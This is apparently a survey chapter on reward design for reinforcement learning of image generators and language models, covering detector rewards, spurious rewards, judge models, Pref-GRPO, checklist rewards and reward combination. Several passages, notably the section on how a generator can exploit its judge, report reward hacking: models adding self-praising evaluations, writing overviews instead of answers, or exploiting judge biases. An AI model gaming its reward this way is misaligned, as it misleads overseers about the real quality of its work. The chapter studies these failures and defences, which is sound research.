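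Partial credit is useful because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of images with equal rewards. Flow-GRPO uses groups of 24 images. If the base model satisfies a prompt 2% of the time, pass-or-fail scoring would give all 24 the same failing score in about 62% of groups.

The detector and CLIP are neural networks, so DeepSeek's objection to neural rewards partly applies to them. They can be defended because they learned to recognise things rather than to predict what people like. People can settle whether a picture contains two cups much more easily than whether it is beautiful.

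Ghosh and colleagues tested GenEval's check against people's judgements of 1,200 images. It agreed with individual annotators 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between annotators. A threshold on CLIP's similarity score did almost as well overall, at 80%, but was 22 percentage points worse at counting. The images came from two generators that had not trained on GenEval and from existing web images, so these figures don't measure how reliable the check is once a generator has learned to score well on it.

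### Scoring words in a picture

Text rendering means drawing legible words, for example on a shop sign. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, every prompt asked for a sign with particular words on it, and a text reader converted the writing in the image into characters. The reward was

$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\, 0\right).$$

Here $N_e$ is the smallest number of single-character edits needed to turn the writing into the requested text, and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of characters requested. If the prompt asks for "BAKERY" and the reader finds "BAKRY", one missing letter out of six gives a reward of about 0.83. As long as the reader can make out the words, the reward doesn't depend on the lettering style or on whether the sign looks like part of the scene.

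### Flow-GRPO's three tasks

Liu and colleagues trained the same base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on the detector reward, the text reward and PickScore, each with and without a KL penalty. The penalty's weight was 0.04 for the detector and text rewards and 0.01 for PickScore. The prompts also differed between tasks, but the other GRPO settings stayed the same.

The model made its training images in 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40, which saved time. These images had blurred details and shifted colours, but comparing them within a group still gave a useful signal, and the final scores at 40 steps were no lower.

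The first column of scores below comes from test prompts for each task. The other three come from DrawBench, a separate and more varied set of prompts. DeQA is a model that rates image quality, including distortion and damaged texture.

| Reward | KL penalty | Score on its own task | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | Objects 63%, text 59%, PickScore 21.7 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
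| Object detector | No | 95% | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| Object detector | Yes | 95% | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text reader | No | 93% | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text reader | Yes | 92% | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.4 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.3 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

The two detector runs are the most informative. Both reached 95% accuracy, so the reward alone didn't show how much they differed in image quality. Without the penalty, the DeQA score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 and ImageReward roughly halved. With the penalty, DeQA stayed almost unchanged and ImageReward rose, although training took longer. The text runs followed the same pattern with a smaller loss of quality.

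Training on PickScore without the penalty reduced the diversity of the model's images but not their quality scores. Liu and colleagues suggest the quality scores did not fall because PickScore overlaps with the measures they used to judge quality, such as ImageReward, which is also a preference reward. The images converged on a single style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. The penalty prevented this too, but the evidence is a set of pictures, not a numerical measure of diversity.

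The kind of reward may explain why the failures differed. PickScore gives every picture a different score, so one style can score higher than all others, and training pushes the model towards it. The detector gives the same top score to every picture with the right objects, so training pushes the model less towards any one style, but the detector also does nothing to keep the pictures sharp.

The detector-trained model learned more than how to handle its training prompts. After training on 60 kinds of object, a model scored 90% on prompts about 20 other kinds, compared with 64% for the base model. After training on groups of two to four objects, it drew groups of five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. Because GenEval supplied both the reward and these tests, a flaw in the detector could inflate both the reward and the test scores. Results on a separate benchmark, T2I-CompBench++,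 provide some reassurance. The score for left-right and similar positions rose from 0.29 to 0.54, and the score for numbers of objects rose from 0.59 to 0.68. The score for texture, which the reward did not measure, fell slightly from 0.73 to 0.72.

### What the checks leave unscored

The detector reward includes no term for lighting, anatomy, background or style. A dog with a badly drawn face receives the full reward if the detector still recognises it as a dog. A KL penalty helps keep these unrewarded features close to what the base model would produce. Without that penalty, a sharp picture and a blurred picture with the same objects score equally under the training objective, and nothing corrects a change that improves the object count but damages the texture.

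The check can also reward compositions that users didn't ask for. Ghosh and colleagues found that overlapping objects of the same kind sometimes confuse the detector, which may merge their boxes. A generator could raise its reward by spacing objects apart, even where they would naturally overlap, as in a stack of cups. The rule about distances between centres creates a similar incentive. Liu and colleagues didn't establish how much of this happened, but they reported occasional reward hacking on certain prompts even with the penalty.

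The detector is also less accurate on simple artistic images, such as clip art, than on photographs. This matters little in GenEval, where every prompt asks for a photo. But if a developer used the same check to train a model to illustrate children's books, its pictures might become more photographic, because objects that look photographed would pass the check more often.

Even a perfectly accurate check leaves such gaps, as the noise from training on JPEG file size showed.

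### Random and incorrect rewards

If a model trained with a checkable reward for correct answers then solves more problems, rewarding correctness presumably caused the improvement. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Spurious Rewards* by replacing the correct-answer reward with worse ones.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Its accuracy before training was 49.4%.

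| Reward | Which answers scored 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Answers that matched the true one | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Answers that matched the most common of 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Answers that matched a chosen wrong one | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Answers that contained a non-empty box | 13.8 |

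Rewards assigned by coin toss, regardless of the answer, produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But the effect depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family, improved with all the non-random rewards, including the reward for incorrect answers. OLMo2-7B improved significantly only with rewards for correct answers. Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse when the reward carried little information.

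Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a behavior that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning and predicted the output, since it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. During training on random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to over 95%.

Further experiments support this account. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points, because that model had no useful coding habit. When the format reward was given only for answers without Python, it no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

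But code can't explain the whole improvement. If every answer had used code with the original 60.9% accuracy, the overall score would have risen by only 11.5 points. Rewarding incorrect answers also worked just as well on MATH-500 when the reward excluded answers that used Python. Shao and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model other useful habits, such as repeating itself less. They also point out that many of the incorrect answers were close to the true ones, so rewarding them could still reinforce mostly sound reasoning.

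### How a coin toss could favour a habit

A random reward should have no average effect, because it is as likely to push an answer's probability up as down. Shao and colleagues argue in the 2026 revision of their paper that the clipping in GRPO breaks this balance. Clipping limits how far an update can usefully move a token's probability from its old value. Write $\rho$ for the new probability divided by the old one and $A$ for the advantage. The clipped objective for that token is

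$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

The clip function replaces $\rho$ with the nearest value between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, and once $\rho$ is below $1-\varepsilon$, a negative advantage no longer pushes it down.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token has an old probability of 0.9. The upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops the upward pushes. The lower limit is 0.72. If the token's probability falls below that by chance, the downward pushes stop while the upward ones continue, so the average push is upwards. A token with an old probability of 0.1 has limits of 0.08 and 0.12 and can reach either, so clipping can stop pushes in both directions. Over many rounds, this difference could make common choices more common,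 including the choice to write Python.

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards with clipping increased both accuracy and the use of code. Runs without clipping did not show this pattern and improved or declined by chance.

### Contamination and other explanations

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that Qwen2.5 had already seen widely used benchmarks during its original training, which makes gains on them unreliable. As evidence, *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model had not seen in training, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

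*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests how contamination could help a model improve during training. Its hypothesis is that the base model has stored many answers but doesn't always retrieve them, and that spurious rewards make it rely on memory instead of reasoning.

Shao and colleagues' own results partly fit this explanation. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the model's training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. But the model also kept its accuracy when the researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems, which stored answers alone can't explain. It may have learned methods for familiar kinds of questions as well as some of the answers.

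Some researchers also dispute the clipping explanation. *Checking the Checkers* describes research that found the clipping bias too small to carry a useful signal and found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.

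*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) puts more emphasis on the starting model and the prompt. Two versions of OLMo-2 changed by different amounts after training on identical outputs with identical random rewards. In another experiment, which used strings of random tokens as prompts, including an instruction to solve a maths problem changed the result substantially. A prompt can bring out useful behaviour that some of the random updates then reinforce.

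The cause remains unsettled because the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping. Whichever explanation is right, a rise in accuracy after rewarding correct answers is weak evidence that the correctness of the reward caused it, unless a random reward fails to produce a similar rise. On MATH-500, rewarding correct answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by only 7.7 points more than rewarding at random did. The results for OLMo2 and for the 2025 AIME are better evidence that correct rewards teach a model something random rewards don't.

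### What DeepSeek added to the checks

R1-Zero's weaknesses came from what its rewards didn't measure. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which didn't lower its reward if the final answer was right. It also had limited ability to write and to answer open-ended questions.

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. A program can check this too, and the reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. Developers can add a reward like this only after they notice a fault and find a way to count it.

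Researchers at DeepSeek found no formula for helpfulness, so they trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3, another of their language models, had picked the better answer in each pair. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that training on these rewards for longer could lead to reward hacking.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the final stage | R1 |
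|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (general requests) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero was nearly as good as the finished model at competition maths, but far behind on everything else in the table. Much of the later improvement came from training on written examples, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. The last gain on ArenaHard also calls for some caution, because the researchers used that benchmark's prompt format when collecting DeepSeek-V3's choices.

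A check is most useful when it covers most of what the user wants. For a competition problem, the user wants almost nothing beyond the correct final answer, so R1-Zero could be valuable even with untidy reasoning. The number and position of the cups are a much smaller part of what makes a picture good, and a generator can get them right while the rest of the picture gets worse. Writing is even harder to check, and Guo and colleagues describe large-scale reinforcement learning as an open challenge for tasks that no reliable reward can evaluate.

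## The case for a general-purpose model as judge

A general-purpose language or vision-language model can read the prompt, inspect the output and assess it against criteria written in ordinary language. Suppose the prompt is "a tired chef holding a birthday cake with three lit candles". A detector may be able to count the candles, but it won't detect whether the chef looks tired. A preference reward might take the chef's expression into account, but the developer doesn't know how much. With a judge model, the developer can ask directly whether the chef looks tired. If the chefs later have too many fingers, the developer can add a question about hands without training a new scorer.

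Judges should also improve as general models do, because a developer can replace a judge with a newer model and keep the same instructions. GenEval's detector, by contrast, will remain limited to 80 kinds of object.

For text, a judge's main attraction is that it can assess tasks with no single right answer, which DeepSeek's checks couldn't. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents checklists marked by a judge as a middle ground between right-or-wrong checks and preference rewards. The researchers say preference rewards tend to pick up length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases. A judge can help even when a program can check the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that some researchers use checklists to penalise faulty steps in a maths solution that happens to end with the right answer.

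### Turning a verdict into a number

Suppose a generator draws the chef correctly but puts four candles on the cake. There are several ways to get a reward from a judge's opinion of this picture. (The example scores below are invented.)

One way to get a graded score from a vision-language model is to use the probability it gives to "yes". In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) insert the prompt into a question with fixed wording, such as: does this figure show "a tired chef holding a birthday cake with three lit candles"? Their score, VQAScore, is the probability that the model's next token is "Yes". A picture with a probability of 0.62 therefore scores 0.62, whereas recording only the model's yes-or-no answer would give it a 1.

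Lin and colleagues designed VQAScore to evaluate generators, and its main advantage is on prompts where the relations between things matter. CLIP often treats a sentence as a bag of words, so it can confuse a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. On Winoground, a test in which each item has two images and two captions to match up, people got 85.5% of items fully correct, and random guessing would get 16.7%. ImageReward scored 12.8%, PickScore 6.8% and HPSv2 4.0%. VQAScore scored two to five times as high as baselines such as CLIP similarity and PickScore.

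A judge can also write a score. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang et al., 2025) trained a judge called UnifiedReward to do this. Some of its training data is images with an average human rating from 1 to 5 and labels for which parts of the prompt people could see in each image. For the four-candle picture, it might write that the chef and the cake are present, the three candles are not, and the overall score is 3.4.

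UnifiedReward can also compare two pictures and write which is better. A single comparison gives only a winner, but comparing a picture with several others gives it a win rate. If the four-candle picture beats five of seven others, its win rate is 5/7, or 0.71.

The last option is a weighted checklist. Gunjal and colleagues give each criterion $j$ a weight $w_j$ and have the judge mark it as met ($c_j = 1$) or not met ($c_j = 0$). The reward is

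$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

They developed this for text, but it works the same way for images. The weights here are those they used for their four categories.

| Criterion | Category and weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A chef is holding a birthday cake | Essential, 1.0 | Yes |
| The cake has exactly three lit candles | Essential, 1.0 | No |
| The chef looks tired | Important, 0.7 | Yes |
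| The picture avoids distorted hands | Pitfall, 0.9 | Yes |
| The setting looks like a kitchen | Optional, 0.3 | Yes |

The weights of the criteria met add up to 2.9 out of 3.9, so the reward is 0.74. A developer can see where the picture lost marks, which a bare score of 0.62 or 3.4 doesn't show.

Splitting a prompt into parts can lose its meaning, though. Lin and colleagues tried an existing method that uses a language model to write the questions. For a prompt about a person talking happily on the phone while another sits angrily, the model wrote "is there another person?" and "is the someone happy?" The answers wouldn't show whether the picture had swapped the two moods.

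### How good an untrained judge is

A capable general-purpose model may still need further training to judge images well. Wang and colleagues tested how often LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, agreed with people about which of two generated images was better. Without special training, it agreed 53.2% of the time, barely better than chance. After training on about 236,000 ratings and comparisons, it agreed 70.9% of the time, ahead of HPSv2 (68.4%) and PickScore (67.2%).

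The same training produced a better judge when the starting model was better. In Qwen2.5-VL, a different family of vision-language models, the 7-billion-parameter version reached 76.0% and the 32-billion-parameter version reached 79.0%. General skill also carries over between tasks. LLaVA-OneVision's agreement rose from 53.2% to 61.8% after training only on judging answers to questions about images, with no examples of judging generated pictures.

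So the claim that judges improve as models improve holds, but UnifiedReward got much of its skill from human ratings. The objection about whose taste a preference reward reflects therefore applies to it too.

Wang and colleagues also trained the image generator SDXL on choices between pairs of images made by GPT-4o, a much more general model than UnifiedReward. SDXL's average ImageReward score rose from 0.84 to 0.92, compared with 1.09 when UnifiedReward made the choices. ImageReward was trained on human choices between images, so its scores may favour a judge trained the same way, but this is still some evidence that a small specialised judge can be more useful than a large general one.

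### What RewardDance scales

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested how the judge's size affects the generator. The judge receives the prompt, a new image, a reference image and instructions listing what to consider. The reward is the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the new image is better than the reference.

Before reinforcement learning begins, the generator makes several images for the prompt, and the judge compares them to find a good reference. Wu and colleagues then train the generator with ReFL, which sends gradients back through the reward. This works because the probability of "yes" changes smoothly with the pixels, unlike a written score.

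Two generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0, were trained with judges of different sizes. People then checked whether the images contained the main things the prompts asked for, and scored them out of 100.

| Judge's parameters | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 72.2 | 79.5 |
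| 8 billion | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Seedream gained far more from the larger judges than FLUX did. Wu and colleagues similarly found that, within the Seedream family, moving from the 8-billion-parameter judge to the 26-billion-parameter one helped the full model more than it helped a version about a fifth of its size. They suggest that large generators need large judges to improve as much as they can.

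They also gave the judge more to work with. For Seedream and the 8-billion-parameter judge, a conventional score for a single image gave 80.7, and the probability of "yes" gave 81.0. Adding a reference image raised this to 81.6, and training the judge on written reasons raised it to 83.6. During the generator's training, the judge answers yes or no before giving any reasons, so the benefit must come from what it learned earlier. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) similarly reports that learning to reason step by step makes a judge more accurate even when it doesn't write out its reasoning.

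Wu and colleagues also claim that large judges resist reward hacking. Their evidence is the variance of the reward over windows of 1,000 training steps. With the 1-billion- and 2-billion-parameter judges, the rewards soon became nearly identical, which they took as a sign that the generator had settled on one kind of high-scoring image. With the 26-billion-parameter judge, the rewards stayed spread out until late in training. Rewards also stayed more varied with a 2-billion-parameter judge that answered "yes" or "no" than with one of the same size that gave a conventional score.

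Their claim that this proves resistance to hacking is too strong. A generator that had actually learned to satisfy every prompt would also earn nearly identical rewards. And a large judge might give widely spread scores to pictures that look much alike, because it is sensitive to small details. Measuring how much the images vary across random seeds would test for collapse more directly. The human scores in the table are better evidence, since a generator that was only exploiting flaws in the 26-billion-parameter judge would be unlikely to gain more than ten points in them. But those scores measure only how well the picture matches the prompt, so a judge could still be encouraging an ugly or monotonous style.

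### When the scores are nearly equal

Judges that score images one at a time often give similar images almost the same score, such as 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.80 for four pictures of the chef. GRPO then magnifies the small differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal scores | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.0043 |
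| Advantages | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 | |
| Very different scores | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Advantages | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 | |

The third picture gets the same encouragement for being better by 0.01 as it would for being better by 0.70.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, a paper by the lead author of UnifiedReward, call this an illusory advantage. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, and averaging over denoising steps, the gradient for one group of $G$ images is

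$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{\sigma} \cdot \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - \mu)\, \nabla_\theta \rho_i,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\rho_i$ is the ratio of an image's new probability to its old one. Dividing by $\sigma$ multiplies the raw differences by about 3 in the group with very different scores and by about 230 in the nearly equal group.

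A small but consistent bias in the judge's scores is more dangerous than small random differences, which would mostly cancel out over thousands of groups and only make training noisy. A judge that scores slightly darker pictures 0.01 higher will do so in group after group, and GRPO will treat that 0.01 as a large difference whenever the pictures are otherwise equal.

This may be what happened when Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on UnifiedReward's scores. The scores kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, the pictures became severely oversaturated, and quality began to collapse around step 160. HPSv2's scores were closer together within each group, which fits the explanation, but two rewards are too few to establish it.

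### Win rates in place of scores

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with comparisons. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images and a judge picks the better one in every pair. The reward for an image is its win rate,

$$w_i = \frac{\text{number of images in the group that image } i \text{ beats}}{G - 1}.$$

Suppose the judge now compares the four chef images in pairs. It prefers the third to all the others, the first to the second and fourth, and the second to the fourth. The win rates of images 1 to 4 are 0.67, 0.33, 1 and 0, and their advantages are about 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 and −1.34.

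Wang and colleagues argue that it's easier to say which of two similar images is better than to score each one accurately. They also say that win rates help because they are more spread out than scores. This second argument is less convincing, because Pref-GRPO still divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages have the same overall size whether the images differ a lot or hardly at all. Turning the original four scores into win rates would give 0, 0, 1 and 0, and exactly the same advantages as before.

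Win rates limit the influence of a single overrated image. In a group of eight, an image that scores well above seven others that score equally has an advantage of 2.6. If the judge instead ranks all eight, the top image's advantage is only 1.5, no matter how high it would have scored.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on the same 5,000 prompts with each reward, using groups of eight images. The pairwise judge was UnifiedReward-Think, a successor to UnifiedReward that generates reasoning before giving a verdict. Their own benchmark, UniGenBench, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether images meet specific requirements in 600 prompts.

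| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 | 70.5 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO did best on all three measures. Its largest gains over training on UnifiedReward's scores were in drawing text (from 34.4 to 47.1) and in prompts that need logical reasoning (from 32.1 to 44.1). Gemini, which scores UniGenBench, is also a judge model, so the benchmark may share some of the pairwise judge's biases. In a sample, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 83% of the requirements. GenEval uses an object detector instead, and the gain over UnifiedReward's scores was smaller there, at 3.3 points compared with 5.8 on UniGenBench.

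The fourth row of the table separates the two changes that Pref-GRPO makes. Turning UnifiedReward's scores into win rates, with the same judge, added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench. The other 5.1 points came from replacing the judge with one that compares images directly and reasons about them. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the switch to relative comparison the key stabilising factor, because on its own it substantially reduced the drift towards dark pictures. Win rates therefore seem to have prevented some of the damage, but most of the improvement came from the better judge.

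Comparisons take longer to compute than scores, because a group of eight pictures contains 28 pairs and a group of sixteen contains 120. In a timing test on eight GPUs, half of them running the judge, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 for groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 for groups of sixteen. The method tolerated some mistakes by the judge. When the researchers reversed 10% of its decisions at random, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. This is a mild test, however, because random mistakes don't consistently favour one kind of picture, as a biased judge would.

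### Checklists for written answers

For text, Gunjal and colleagues compared checklists with a single overall score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Another model wrote a separate checklist for each training question. They tested the trained model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by doctors.

One of their example questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The essential criteria are applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Explaining why doctors shouldn't correct the whole deficit at once is classed as important. A judge asked for a mark out of ten without these criteria would have to know all this already.

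The model that writes a checklist can consult a reference answer (a good answer written in advance), so part of the checklist's benefit could come from that answer. The experiments separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of the reference answer.

| Judge's task | HealthBench score without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Give a mark out of ten | 23.9% | 31.7% |
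| Read a checklist, then give a mark out of ten | 32.0% | 35.9% |

A checklist improved the score by 8.1 points without reference answers and by 4.2 with them. Checklists written by people did about as well as the best ones written by a model, at 34.8%.

HealthBench uses checklists to mark answers, so it may favour a model trained with them. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that doesn't have this problem, training with checklists improved accuracy by up to 7% relative to training on plain marks, a much smaller benefit than on HealthBench.

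The exact weights seem to matter little. In both checklist rows of the table, the judge read the whole list and gave one mark, which worked better overall than adding up separately weighted items. Removing the importance labels didn't hurt (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them, in a separate set of runs). But writing a new checklist for each question did matter, as a fixed list of general virtues, such as being concise, did worse.

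Gunjal and colleagues didn't train a model on a preference reward, so their figures can't show whether a checklist works better. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) argues that it does. The paper recommends objective criteria that each cover one thing, on the grounds that wrongly rewarding a bad answer often does more harm in training than wrongly rejecting a good one.

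For images, Wang and colleagues compared UnifiedReward's written scores with preference rewards by training FLUX.1-dev with GRPO. The CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 34.40 to 33.61 after training on PickScore and to 33.35 after training on HPSv2. With UnifiedReward it barely changed, at 34.43, and the aesthetic score was slightly higher than with either preference reward. No one could have predicted the dark pictures in the later paper from these numbers.

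### How a generator can exploit its judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score $J$ for an answer as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon.$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the total effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is random error. Training can raise $J$ by improving the answers or by exploiting the judge's biases. The paper's examples include biases towards long answers, flattery and assurances that the answer is good. Language models also tend to rate text higher when it resembles their own, which is a particular concern when the judge and the generator are versions of the same model.

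Some of the tricks are crude. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions earlier research in which models fooled the judge by adding long evaluations of their own answers. For instance, a medical answer might end with a statement that it covers all the relevant risks, and a careless judge could mark that criterion as met without checking. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. Images can fool a judge in similar ways. Written numbers, for example, misled LLaVA about how many animals a picture contained.

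One simple response is to add criteria against known tricks, such as a rule that self-praise earns no credit. Another is to use a stronger judge, but this is more expensive because the judge has to read every output in training. Checklists may reduce the need for a stronger judge. Gunjal and colleagues found that checklists made judges of every size agree better with human preferences, and helped small judges most.

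*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes the checklist harder to exploit by removing a random selection of criteria at each training step. It removes the same criteria for every answer to a prompt so that their rewards remain comparable. Removing 30–50% worked best. The paper also used a stronger judge to check for hacking, and found that ordinary checklist training taught the model to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. Dropping criteria should help with tricks aimed at particular criteria. It seems less likely to help with a bias that affects all of them, because a judge that is lenient towards long answers will be lenient about whichever criteria remain.

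Sometimes the checklist itself is wrong. A science question in the data of Gunjal and colleagues asks about "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The model that wrote the checklist copied the word and made explaining what immulcifiers do an important criterion, so an answer that sensibly said there was no such thing could lose marks. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in checklists before training starts, and presents this as a complement to methods such as Rubric Dropout.

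Fixing the checklist doesn't correct the judge's own errors, and adding a second judge helps only partly. A stronger model can catch tricks that a weaker one misses, but if both favor long answers, their agreement that a long answer is good is little evidence of its quality.

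## The case for combining several rewards

Rewards of different kinds tend to make different mistakes. The object detector in Liu and colleagues' experiments gave blurred pictures full marks as long as they contained the right objects. A preference reward would probably have scored those pictures lower, and the detector would have marked down an attractive picture with a missing cup. If every reward measures only part of what people want, a model that must satisfy several at once should have fewer ways to raise its score without making better pictures.

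Adding a second reward discourages a model from exploiting the first only if the second penalizes the exploit. Suppose a generator learns to cover its pictures in lens flare, which raises an aesthetic reward by 0.5. A second reward that subtracts 0.6 for lens flare removes the incentive. One that subtracts 0.2 still leaves a net gain of 0.3, and one that also overrates lens flare increases the gain.

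### Preference, composition and fairness together

In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 2 on three rewards that have little in common. The first was ImageReward. The second, for composition, was an object detector's average confidence in finding the objects named in the prompt, such as the apple and the avocado in "an apple next to an avocado". The third, for diversity of skin tone in pictures of people, scored a batch of images instead of a single one.

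For each prompt, the model made 16 pictures, and a classifier sorted them into four skin-tone categories. If $p_a$ is the share of pictures in category $a$, the reward was

$$r = -\sqrt{\sum_{a=1}^{4} \left(p_a - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2}.$$

Sixteen pictures split evenly among the four categories get the maximum reward of 0, while sixteen in a single category get about −0.87. A reward that scores each image separately couldn't express this goal, because diversity is a property of a group of portraits.

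Zhang and colleagues trained one model on each reward and another on all three.

| Training reward | ImageReward | Object detection score | Distance from an even mix of skin tones (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Composition | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| Skin-tone diversity | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
| All three | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

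Training on ImageReward alone made the mix of skin tones less even than in the base model, and training on skin tone alone cut the ImageReward score by about two thirds. The joint model beat the base model on all three measures, but each single-reward model was still best at its own task. Zhang and colleagues say the joint model reached over 80% of the single-reward models' performance. That is true of the raw scores, but the joint model achieved only 84%, 66% and 77% of their improvements over the base model. All three measures are essentially the rewards used in training, so the results show that the rewards can rise together but not whether the pictures improved in other ways.

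The joint training gave each of the three rewards its own prompts and updated the model for one reward after another, so the rewards were never added together. A picture of an apple and an avocado therefore got no ImageReward score, and being ugly didn't lower its reward. Improvements learned on one set of prompts could carry over to another only through the model's shared parameters. To keep a trick like the lens flare from raising the total reward, several rewards have to score the same picture.

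### Weighted sums

The simplest way to do that is to multiply each reward by a weight and add up the results. Clark and colleagues' three-reward model, which drew the raccoon so reliably, used weights of 10 for PickScore, 2 for HPSv2 and 0.05 for the aesthetic score. This doesn't mean that PickScore mattered 200 times as much as beauty. Their method backpropagates through the rewards, so the direction of each update is

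$$\sum_k w_k \nabla_\theta r_k,$$

and a reward's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the size of its gradient. Clark and colleagues explain that the three gradients differed greatly in size, and that they settled on these weights by trying a few settings and looking at the samples.

The scores also have very different scales. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on one reward at a time. Training on the Human Preference Score (HPS) raised HPS only from 0.286 to 0.299, yet the trained model's picture scored higher than the base model's for 88% of prompts. The aesthetic score rose from 6.28 to 6.34 as a side effect. In an unweighted sum of the two scores, this side effect would count almost five times as much as the improvement in HPS.

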